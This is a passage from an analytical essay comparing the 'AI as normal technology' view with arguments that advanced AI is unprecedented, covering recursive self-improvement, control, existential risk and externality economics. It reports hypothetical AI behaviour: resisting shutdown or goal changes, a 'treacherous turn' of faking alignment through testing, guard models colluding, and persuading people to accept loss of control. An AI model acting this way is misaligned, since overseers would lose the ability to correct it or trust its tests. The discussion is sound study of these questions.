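Ethan Zuckerman, who writes about technology and has programmed for more than forty years, is sympathetic to this view but dislikes the word "normal". In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), he worries that it suggests a machine that behaves in ways people understand. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered most questions with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people asked about the weather. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what looked like the hidden instruction responsible. Zuckerman says it is plausible either that an engineer worded an instruction badly or that Grok made up a convincing account of its own behaviour. When he learned to program, by contrast, the mistakes were his, because the computer did exactly what he told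 it to do.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it would not have signalled that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. This reply addresses a worry about unpredictable societies better than Zuckerman's worry about unpredictable machines. Their engineering proposals come closer to addressing his, since a circuit breaker can stop a system that nobody fully understands. Auditing and monitoring such a system are harder, because the people doing it need some idea of what to look for.

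The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a different complaint in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025). He writes that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping social consequences but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what those will be. He thinks predictions of superintelligence are no better, because they miss how strange things already are.

### AI as a social technology

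Farrell developed his alternative with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. Unlike steam and electricity, which had social effects, these inventions are themselves ways of organising what people know and do.

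The price of bread compresses information about the harvest, the baker's rent and the cost of diesel into one number, so a buyer doesn't need to know about any of them. The compression is lossy, meaning that it discards information, and nobody can work back from the price to everything behind it. Election results, official categories and GDP also leave out most of the detail and are useful for that reason. On this view, a large language model does something similar with an enormous body of text, and it lets people rearrange what it has summarised. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers paid to rate the chatbot's answers.

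Farrell and Shalizi conclude that it is a category error to regard large models as agents in the making. Like a large model, a library catalogue gives people access to what others have written, but people don't expect it to form plans. Farrell and colleagues say that an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, revises its picture of that world and sets itself new goals, and they think large models don't do this. They attribute the confusion partly to storytelling. People have always passed on information through invented characters such as Peter Rabbit, and a chatbot is another such character. The four accept that somebody might eventually build a real artificial agent, since human brains show that it is possible, but they consider that a separate question from how large models are affecting society.

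This view treats externalities, unusually, as one kind of information that a market's summary loses, such as information about carbon emissions. A carbon tax can restore the missing information, but a state has to impose it, and states also rely on summaries that lose information. For example, before 2008 central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

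Large models also have gaps. They tend to be least accurate about situations that were rare or absent in their training data, so people in unusual circumstances are likely to bear more of the errors. The political scientist Daniel Berliner argued in 2024 that this matters when governments use AI to read public comments. The software is good at finding common themes but bad at picking out the one comment that raises a new problem, which is often where a newly discovered side effect would first appear.

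Farrell and Shalizi expect people whom AI systems disadvantage to have trouble explaining what happened to them, as farmers did with grain grading in the nineteenth century. The historian William Cronon described how Chicago merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed, but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system did it. A diffuse harm of this kind would be especially hard to address, because a court or regulator usually needs someone to describe the damage first.

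They also doubt that more capable AI could simply take over the work of officials. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described how an American work-relief agency had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. No common unit measures both aims, so better calculation doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other. Pigou's rule has the same limitation whenever a cost can't readily be priced.

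### The Singularity that already happened

Farrell and Shalizi answer the claim that AI will be unprecedented by pointing to the Industrial Revolution. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a "Singularity", when machines more intelligent than humans would bring the human era to an end. Shalizi replied in 2010, in a passage that Farrell quotes at length, that the Singularity had already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. In his account, technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, distance mattered far less, and people's work and ways of thinking changed beyond recognition. The Industrial Revolution also produced vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and modern bureaucracies, which could ruin people without anyone intending it. Shalizi considered the Singularity over by 1918, but Farrell treats electrification, computers and AI as stages of a single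 slow transformation that is still going on.

On this view, AI has precedents, but they give no reason to expect a mild result. The Industrial Revolution was often terrible for the people who lived through it, though most of their descendants benefited. Farrell and Shalizi have compared markets, bureaucracies and language models to shoggoths, the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their masters.

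Comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies also causes a problem for externality ethics that comparing it with electricity does not. If AI is the same type of system as they are, it could change the prices and public institutions that economists rely on to measure and correct side effects. A regulator might use a language model to sort complaints, summarise evidence and draft rules, and would then miss some of what the model leaves out. That would weaken the condition that an outside institution can step in, even without a superintelligence.

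Proving that large models are not agents would remove one reason to fear losing control of them, but other reasons would remain. Companies now run these models as agents that work through long tasks, whether or not the models have goals in the full sense that Gopnik and the others had in mind. Farrell's own examples, such as markets, also show that a system can be hard to control without being an agent.

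### How the normal view had changed by late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take only the transformative power seriously. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. The three researchers want more work from people who take both seriously.

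One example is medicine. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that drug discovery was never the bottleneck, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree with the sceptics about the bottleneck but want to know what comes next, such as whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing.

The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so helps build its successors. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a few sentences about this. In September they said it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside their technical design. By November 2026 the first item on their research agenda was measuring progress towards it. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where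 success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, frontier AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is sensible because such results can go out of date quickly.

They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now sound more urgent about that change. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. The 2026 announcement opens with the claim that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change. The two statements are compatible, since controlling AI and adapting to it are different tasks, but the second implies that institutions must do much more.

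The new lab's purpose is also in some tension with the forecast. Slow institutions are the main reason to expect slow effects, and the lab wants to speed some of them up. If reformers shortened drug trials and modernised the professions, AI's benefits would arrive sooner, and so might some of its external costs. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that reform is slow too. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

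### Does the view deny that AI could be unprecedented?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than it was in 2025. They point out that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have thought about an industrial society, but trying to predict computers would have been futile. Yet they also call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, which seems to rule out the main way AI might be unlike anything before. That doesn't fit perfectly with leaving the distant future open.

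The guide contains a more modest version of the thesis, which is that a long causal chain connects an increase in AI capability to its effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, close to a tautology for anyone who already agrees. It is probably true, but it would also be true of a world heading for disaster in which people had many chances to intervene and missed them. It does not imply the stronger claims that give real guidance, such as the forecast that economic effects will take decades and the judgement that controlling AI isn't especially hard.

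Narayanan and Kapoor's position differs across the four meanings of "unprecedented". They accept that AI's effects could be enormous in scale and that its methods could improve very quickly, but they deny that its effects on the economy will spread as quickly. They also deny that AI systems will gain dangerous power if people take ordinary care about what they hand over. They say least about irreversibility. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

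In a post on the forum LessWrong called *ai is not normal technology*, a critic objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically correct, since something can arrive slowly and still be new. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite rely on that inference. They say that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to apply unless there is specific evidence to the contrary, which puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is different. This explains why a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, takes them to mean that new laws against catastrophe would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets.

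They write in the guide that a new breakthrough in capability should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. But they concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Thompson, who counts their essay among the best writing on AI, also has self-improvement in mind when he remarks that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets.

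On this view, AI could be unprecedented, but people should not plan around that yet because they will be better able to prepare once the nearer future has arrived. That was good advice about computers in 1780, because waiting did not make computers harder to govern when they came. The same advice about AI assumes that people will still be able to correct these systems by the time they understand them. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now directs, thinks they might not be.

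## The view that advanced AI breaks the comparison

The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It replied to the two Princeton researchers in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its case relies on two older arguments, one about machines that design machines and the other about machines that pursue aims.

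### A machine that designs machines

The statistician I. J. Good made the first argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good's conclusion that this would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's abstract begins by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early.

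Tools have long helped people make better tools. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design computer chips on computers. But people supplied the designs, so the tools improved no faster than engineers could think, whereas Good's machine would supply the designs as well.

The argument doesn't show how long each improvement would take, and later ones may be harder to find. Suppose the first takes a year and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. The whole series, including the first, fits into four years no matter how many improvements there are, unless a physical limit such as a shortage of chips slows them. If each improvement instead needs three times as much work as the one before, the second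 takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows even though machines are doing the research.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) describes a project with outside economists to model this feedback, partly to find out whether to expect AI progress to accelerate. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff.

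The loop has partly started. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also tests how much each model it releases can speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects a model to train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though perhaps not a frontier model.

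Faster progress would not by itself make AI a different kind of thing. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* contrasts a Bugatti that goes 100 miles an hour faster, which a bystander might barely notice, with one that learns to fly. Good's argument gives a reason to expect faster progress, while the argument from agency is about AI becoming a different kind of thing.

### Machines with aims

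People could study and correct the effects of earlier technologies. Chlordecone stays in the soil for centuries, but it can't act to avoid detection. An AI system that pursued aims could anticipate a correction and act to prevent it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument in five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
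2. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
3. Through Good's feedback loop, the system becomes far more capable than people.
4. People notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goal. It resists, because either change would stop it achieving the goal it has.
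5. Since it is better than people at planning and persuasion, it foresees what they will try and defeats them.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely. The second step is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that a system planning far ahead around a fixed goal would have a reason to resist correction, not that training will produce such a system. Farrell and colleagues' argument that large models are not agents applies here.

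*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a related possibility called a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during training but reveals different priorities once it is in use and capable enough. If a system could do this, passing a safety test would be weak evidence that it is safe.

Regulators have faced something similar, since companies also anticipate and evade rules. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. But people at Volkswagen wrote that software, and courts could fine the company and send some of its staff to prison. If an AI system evaded a test for its own ends, there might be no person who had planned the deception.

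Another version of the claim doesn't depend on AI having aims. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that lawmakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because some advanced systems have become centres of power that shape information and coordinate behaviour. That may be a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that AI is unprecedented, because markets and bureaucracies have long held that kind of power.

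### Objections about speed and capability

The first of the AI Futures Project's six objections to the normal technology view is that advanced AI will not spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The project answers that courts and hospitals are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions arranging it. Its scenario also needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly.

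Narayanan and Kapoor reply to part of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they cite an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors in the survey used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is good evidence about doctors, but it has little bearing on AI companies, which can use a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their original analysis. They also accept, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Slow diffusion therefore protects workers more than it protects the victims of an attack.

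The second objection concerns limits on how fast AI can progress. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The project concludes that AI was slow because it needed too much data, a weakness that better methods could remove. A commenter who has taught people to ride motorcycles doubts this explanation. Without being told to, learners turn the handlebars the opposite way from what they would expect, so they may be drawing on evolved abilities.

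Others support Narayanan and Kapoor's reply on self-improvement, that the main obstacles lie outside an AI system's design. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance and integration with old systems among the delays that would remain even if models improved rapidly. Anthropic, which takes self-improvement very seriously, agrees that greater intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". These limits slow changes in society more than work inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also said in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a claim that became harder to defend after Anthropic published its figures the next year.

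The third dispute is about whether "superintelligence" means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale. The AI Futures Project cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. It's unclear whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. The project also sees no reason for ability to stop at the human level. In forecasting, for example, the "superforecasters" whom Philip Tetlock identified outperformed pundits, and teams with better tools outperformed those individuals.

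The *guide* replies that this view mistakes a claim about tools for a claim about biology. Because people can use AI too, progress in AI raises both sides of the comparison. In *ai is not normal technology*, the LessWrong critic answers that this reply makes the claim true by definition, because it credits people with everything AI achieves. Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer chess teams for years, but by about 2013 the human had become useless. A fairer test would be whether a team does worse without the human.

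Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception. The critic offers protein structure prediction as a second case. Human-designed methods stalled at around 40% accuracy, and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to call this an exception too, and each new exception makes it harder to believe that such tasks are rare.

The critic also thinks that events are already refuting the two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting, and a linear extrapolation puts them level with superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching superforecasters would not refute a prediction that AI won't *meaningfully outperform* trained people, though overtaking them soon afterwards would. On persuasion, the critic cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details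 about its opponents, beat people in most one-to-one debates. But people lose very little by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction was about getting them to act against their own interests. The critic's other examples, in which chatbots may have contributed to suicides, involve serious harm but don't compare AI with a skilled human manipulator.

### Objections about control and waiting

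Fourth, the AI Futures Project doubts that control can work without alignment. It supports monitoring and restricted access for early systems, because these measures gain time. For much more capable systems, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password stops every attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies therefore worry about their own staff's loyalty as well as about passwords. Using one AI system to guard another doesn't solve the problem if both are misaligned, since they could make a deal.

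Narayanan and Kapoor have repeated that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard, but they haven't answered the comparison with Mossad. To answer it, they would have to argue that no AI system will acquire an intelligence service's resources, because people will keep limiting its access. The two camps came closer in a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), which describes alignment as unsolved and recommends that people stop AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring.

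The fifth objection is to setting aside "speculative" risks, meaning those whose true probability might be zero. The project interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as telling policymakers not to focus on them. They gave nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. The project also cites early March 2020, when some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. The LessWrong critic adds that more research could settle where an asteroid is heading, whereas the danger from AI depends on billions of choices people have yet to make. The critic's most concrete example is engineered disease, which needs only an AI system that makes pathogens easier to design and a person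 who wants to use one.

I have found no direct reply on whether the distinction makes sense.

The *guide* declines to answer the project point by point. Kapoor and Narayanan came closest to an answer in May 2026, when they argued that restrictions need a stronger justification when they come before any demonstrated harm, especially if less restrictive measures could deal with the risk. That argument is about what to do about an uncertain risk. To save the distinction itself, they would have to say that nuclear war has a history of use and near misses that people can reason from, and that an AI takeover has none.

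Finally, the project objects to waiting until a risk is close. It guesses from the comparison with industrialisation and electricity that Narayanan and Kapoor put the stranger future 50 to 100 years away, though they have given no date. Even if it is that far off, the project says, people now wish that earlier generations had built nuclear power stations and used antibiotics more sparingly. In the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. That argument applies only to drastic measures and leaves room for modest early ones. The project counts the pair as about 75% allies.

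The LessWrong critic calls AI abnormal, however slowly it arrives, because it imitates human thought, whereas earlier technologies complemented it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* similarly argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the normal-technology view allows for systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the word describes how to treat AI. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether old ways of treating technology would still work.

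### Philosophical doubts about existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The reviewers object that nobody can verify or falsify such predictions, and that the usual formula for risk, the size of a loss times its probability, is hard to apply to them. They would rather study the companies and infrastructure on which any AI future depends.

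The criticism of those papers seems deserved, but the five-step argument doesn't mention consciousness. Researchers can also test some of its steps without waiting for a catastrophe, for example by checking whether systems resist shutdown. The reviewers are right that this wouldn't test the whole argument, because a model that resists shutdown in an experiment may still be easy to shut down.

Swoboda and colleagues examine three other objections. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They find little evidence for this. For instance, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Even if the talk did distract people, that would be a reason to talk less about the risk and wouldn't show that the risk is unreal.

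Another objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or badly informed, so society should work on those failings. Swoboda and colleagues respond by imagining researchers who each behave sensibly but whose separate discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender could call the researchers' failure to coordinate a human failing. But if every technological accident counts as a human failing, the objection is no longer a guide to what to fix, and finding out might require studying the disaster scenarios that the objection was supposed to make unnecessary to study.

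The third objection is that people will have many chances to stop. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. Others point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are unreliable, because it could make money on financial markets or manipulate people into helping it. This reply relies heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If the word means something better than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion, then it will be hard to contain, and the open question is whether anyone can build it.

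Checkpoints before that point look more promising, but AI companies decide separately whether to stop. Anthropic says that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads, and that a useful pause would need several laboratories in different countries to verify that the others had stopped. This is itself an externality, since a company that stops bears the losses, while everyone benefits from the added safety.

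### What happens to the externality method

If the case is right and somebody builds such a system, a critic of the externality method could conclude that the method gives bad answers or, more strongly, that it gives none. The five conditions from the first section don't all support the same conclusion.

| Condition | What could break it | What happens to the method |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable producer | Agency, and scale | It charges the wrong party, or nobody |
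| Victims who can receive compensation | Irreversibility | It has no figure to use |
| Marginal changes | Scale, and speed | It can give two conflicting answers |
| Stable preferences | Agency, and scale | It can give two conflicting answers |
| An outside institution able to act | Speed, and agency | It gives an answer that nobody can enforce |

Coase's cattle-raiser doesn't choose where a steer wanders but can put up a fence, and the steer won't look for weak points in it as an advanced AI might. With AI, one company might train a model, a second adapt it, and a customer give it a task, which it carries out by hiring another company's AI agent. If harm comes from a plan that none of them chose or could have foreseen, it's hard to say who produced it. Scale makes this worse. Grey and Segerie note that when harm emerges from many interacting systems, responsibility spreads across so many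 actors that ordinary accountability fails. The law can still make someone pay, as it does with cattle, but that person may not be the one best able to prevent the harm.

Irreversibility is a more serious problem. After extinction there is nobody to compensate, and no payment promised beforehand could make up for it. The weaker economic test, whether the winners could compensate the losers, fails for the same reason. A permanent loss of control might leave everyone alive, but a court could not make the system pay damages, and money might buy little if people no longer controlled what the economy produced. In both cases the method lacks a price for the loss itself. Whether it could price a small chance of the loss is a separate question.

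The third condition fails in a way that economists have understood since 1941, when Tibor Scitovsky found a flaw in the compensation test. A large change can alter prices so much that the winners could compensate the losers for making it, but the losers could afterwards compensate the winners for reversing it. The test then approves both the change and its reversal. The robot factory was too small to cause this, but an AI system that drove most wages towards zero and multiplied the value of land and computer chips might be large enough. If the change were fast, the prices in a cost-benefit study could also be out of date before anyone finished it.

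A similar problem arises when people's preferences can be changed. Advertising already changes them, but an AI system with aims might do so to avoid correction. Suppose it persuaded most people that they didn't mind losing control over it. Surveys would show a huge external cost before the change and almost none afterwards, and Pigou's rule provides no way to choose between the two results.

The last condition is that some institution outside the transaction can step in. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. The article presents this as a sign that AI is developing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The episode also shows that a government can act quickly when the product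 runs on one company's computers. It would have much less power over a system that had copied itself elsewhere, or one that its own officials relied on for advice about whether to intervene. In those cases, a regulator might be unable to collect a tax even if it had calculated the right amount.

The stronger conclusion therefore holds for only some decisions. The method may be useless for judging whether a transformed world would be worth its costs, because the transformation would change the prices and preferences the calculation needs. It is still useful for assessing a data centre's noise or a faulty chatbot. The hard cases lie in between, such as a company deciding whether to train a somewhat more capable model. That decision looks marginal, and the people affected are still alive to object, but it might be the step that starts Good's feedback loop.

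## Attempts to treat unprecedented AI as an externality problem

Some writers accept that AI may be unlike any earlier technology and still explain the danger mainly by harms that fall on outsiders. They compare a company deciding whether to train a more capable model to Pigou's factory owner, because the company collects the gains and shares the risk with everyone else. They differ about where the harm would come from. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about discoveries that a society can't defend itself against. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger worry about what many AI systems and their owners could together do to the world, and two later accounts describe slow damage to the institutions people depend on.

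### Dangers nobody knew were there

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing, but it turned into tritium, a fuel for fusion, far faster than they expected. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused many deaths, though people still dispute how many.

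In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses the test as an example of outstanding scientists overlooking a deadly possibility in nature. He adds that physicists had calculated in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere's nitrogen and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it couldn't, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium rather than this.

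His argument also depends on the claim that beneficial and dangerous technologies can come from the same knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and it's hard to see how anyone could have had only the benefits. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate the lions from the lambs.

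If superintelligence speeds up science, it should speed up discoveries of both kinds. Sceptics answer that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experimental results. Nielsen agrees that some bottlenecks would remain and new ones would appear, but he still expects science to go much faster. Protection might not keep up, because defending against a new threat often requires a whole society to change its rules and habits.

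Nielsen worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a simple and inexpensive procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. The atomic bomb wasn't one, since it took a huge national effort, but it shows why such recipes are hard to rule out. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, called the bomb project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and was sure the bomb would not go off. To someone who didn't know about chain reactions, it would seem absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city.

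The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such recipes exist. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. The order of inventions matters too, because a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. Nielsen fears that some recipes would be almost impossible to defend against in any order, and he thinks people will probably find them eventually, though he admits this is hard to argue for in detail.

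### When markets supply safety

Nielsen uses the term "supply of safety" for how much protection a society's markets and institutions produce. Sometimes markets produce a lot. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three of them soon broke up in flight. De Havilland strengthened the cabin, but sales never recovered. Other manufacturers studied the crashes and built safer aircraft. Over the past 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50.

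Regulators deserve more credit than this account gives them. Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation among the industries that raced to the bottom on safety until regulation stopped them, and Nielsen acknowledges that markets often get help from regulators. He also reports asking a senior safety official at a major airline what single change the official would make. The official chose rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate. Nielsen takes this as a sign that demand for safety in aviation is already strong. It could equally show that a market supplies only as much safety as customers want.

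The market made refrigerators safer to use but failed to protect the ozone layer. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers solved that problem by switching to CFCs, but decades later scientists found that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. Customers had no reason to pay for a refrigerator that spared the ozone layer, so governments had to act together, through the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. After some hesitation, Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported the change because it had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them.

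Fire is a harder case because it spreads to people who did nothing to start it. By 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, alarms and compliance with building codes. Many people dislike the codes, but each building that follows them makes its neighbours safer.

Nielsen concludes from such cases that markets supply safety well when an accident harms customers immediately and they can see what caused it. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with polluted rivers. People have often still responded impressively to such harms, but their response depends on agreement about how bad the threat is.

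AI fits the second group badly enough to alarm him. He expects dangerous capabilities to stay hidden inside models for a long time. He also expects harm to come often from the progress of a whole field, so that nobody can attribute it to one company, and the same capabilities to do a lot of good. The market gives the least protection against the gravest risks, because an AI company will take credit for a new drug but is much less likely to accept responsibility for a weapon that somebody else makes with a different model built on its know-how.

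This argument treats harm from AI as an externality, though Nielsen calls AI "far from a classic case" of one. Burning petrol does some harm every time, whereas most uses of AI are harmless or beneficial. Guns also have legitimate uses, but people can estimate how much damage a gun could do, and nobody can reliably do that for an advanced AI system. Selling a fairly harmless early system may also cause harm later, because the revenue pays for new systems that may be far more dangerous.

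Nielsen considers a Pigouvian "danger tax" on AI. He writes that the appropriate tax on a system able to wipe out humanity would be "essentially unbounded". For lesser dangers, somebody would have to work out a figure. Even for carbon, which is far easier to measure than the latent danger in a model, estimates of the damage from a tonne of emissions were about $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. The tax would also make careful users pay for what malicious ones do. Nielsen still thinks the tax is worth trying on narrower problems, such as security vulnerabilities. He dislikes the word "externality" because it treats prices as the main way for people to coordinate when there are many others.

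### Aligned AI and "safe" matches

Cities became safer from fire because people changed what was around the match. Safety matches prevent some accidents by lighting only on a prepared surface, but once lit they will burn a curtain as well as any other match. Nielsen thinks AI safety likewise requires more than aligned models. A company may get its own model to behave well, but the danger comes from what the model's knowledge makes possible, and other people can use that knowledge without the company's restrictions.

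The first superintelligent systems may be aligned, but Nielsen expects that later ones won't be, or will follow very different values. Anyone who has a model's files can train it further, and one research group spent only a few hundred dollars making an openly released model far more helpful with dangerous requests. Keeping the files secret delays this, but the know-how spreads anyway. GPT-3 was regarded as huge and very expensive in 2020, and four years later many free models were far better. He also expects armed forces and some companies to want versions without restrictions.

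Nielsen suspects that alignment work brings the danger closer. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it racial slurs and Holocaust denial. Failures like this gave OpenAI and Anthropic a commercial reason to develop training methods that make models behave acceptably. Better-behaved products attract more customers, whose money helps pay for more capable models. On this view, much alignment work is safety work that markets already supply, and it may draw talented people away from safety work that markets don't supply.

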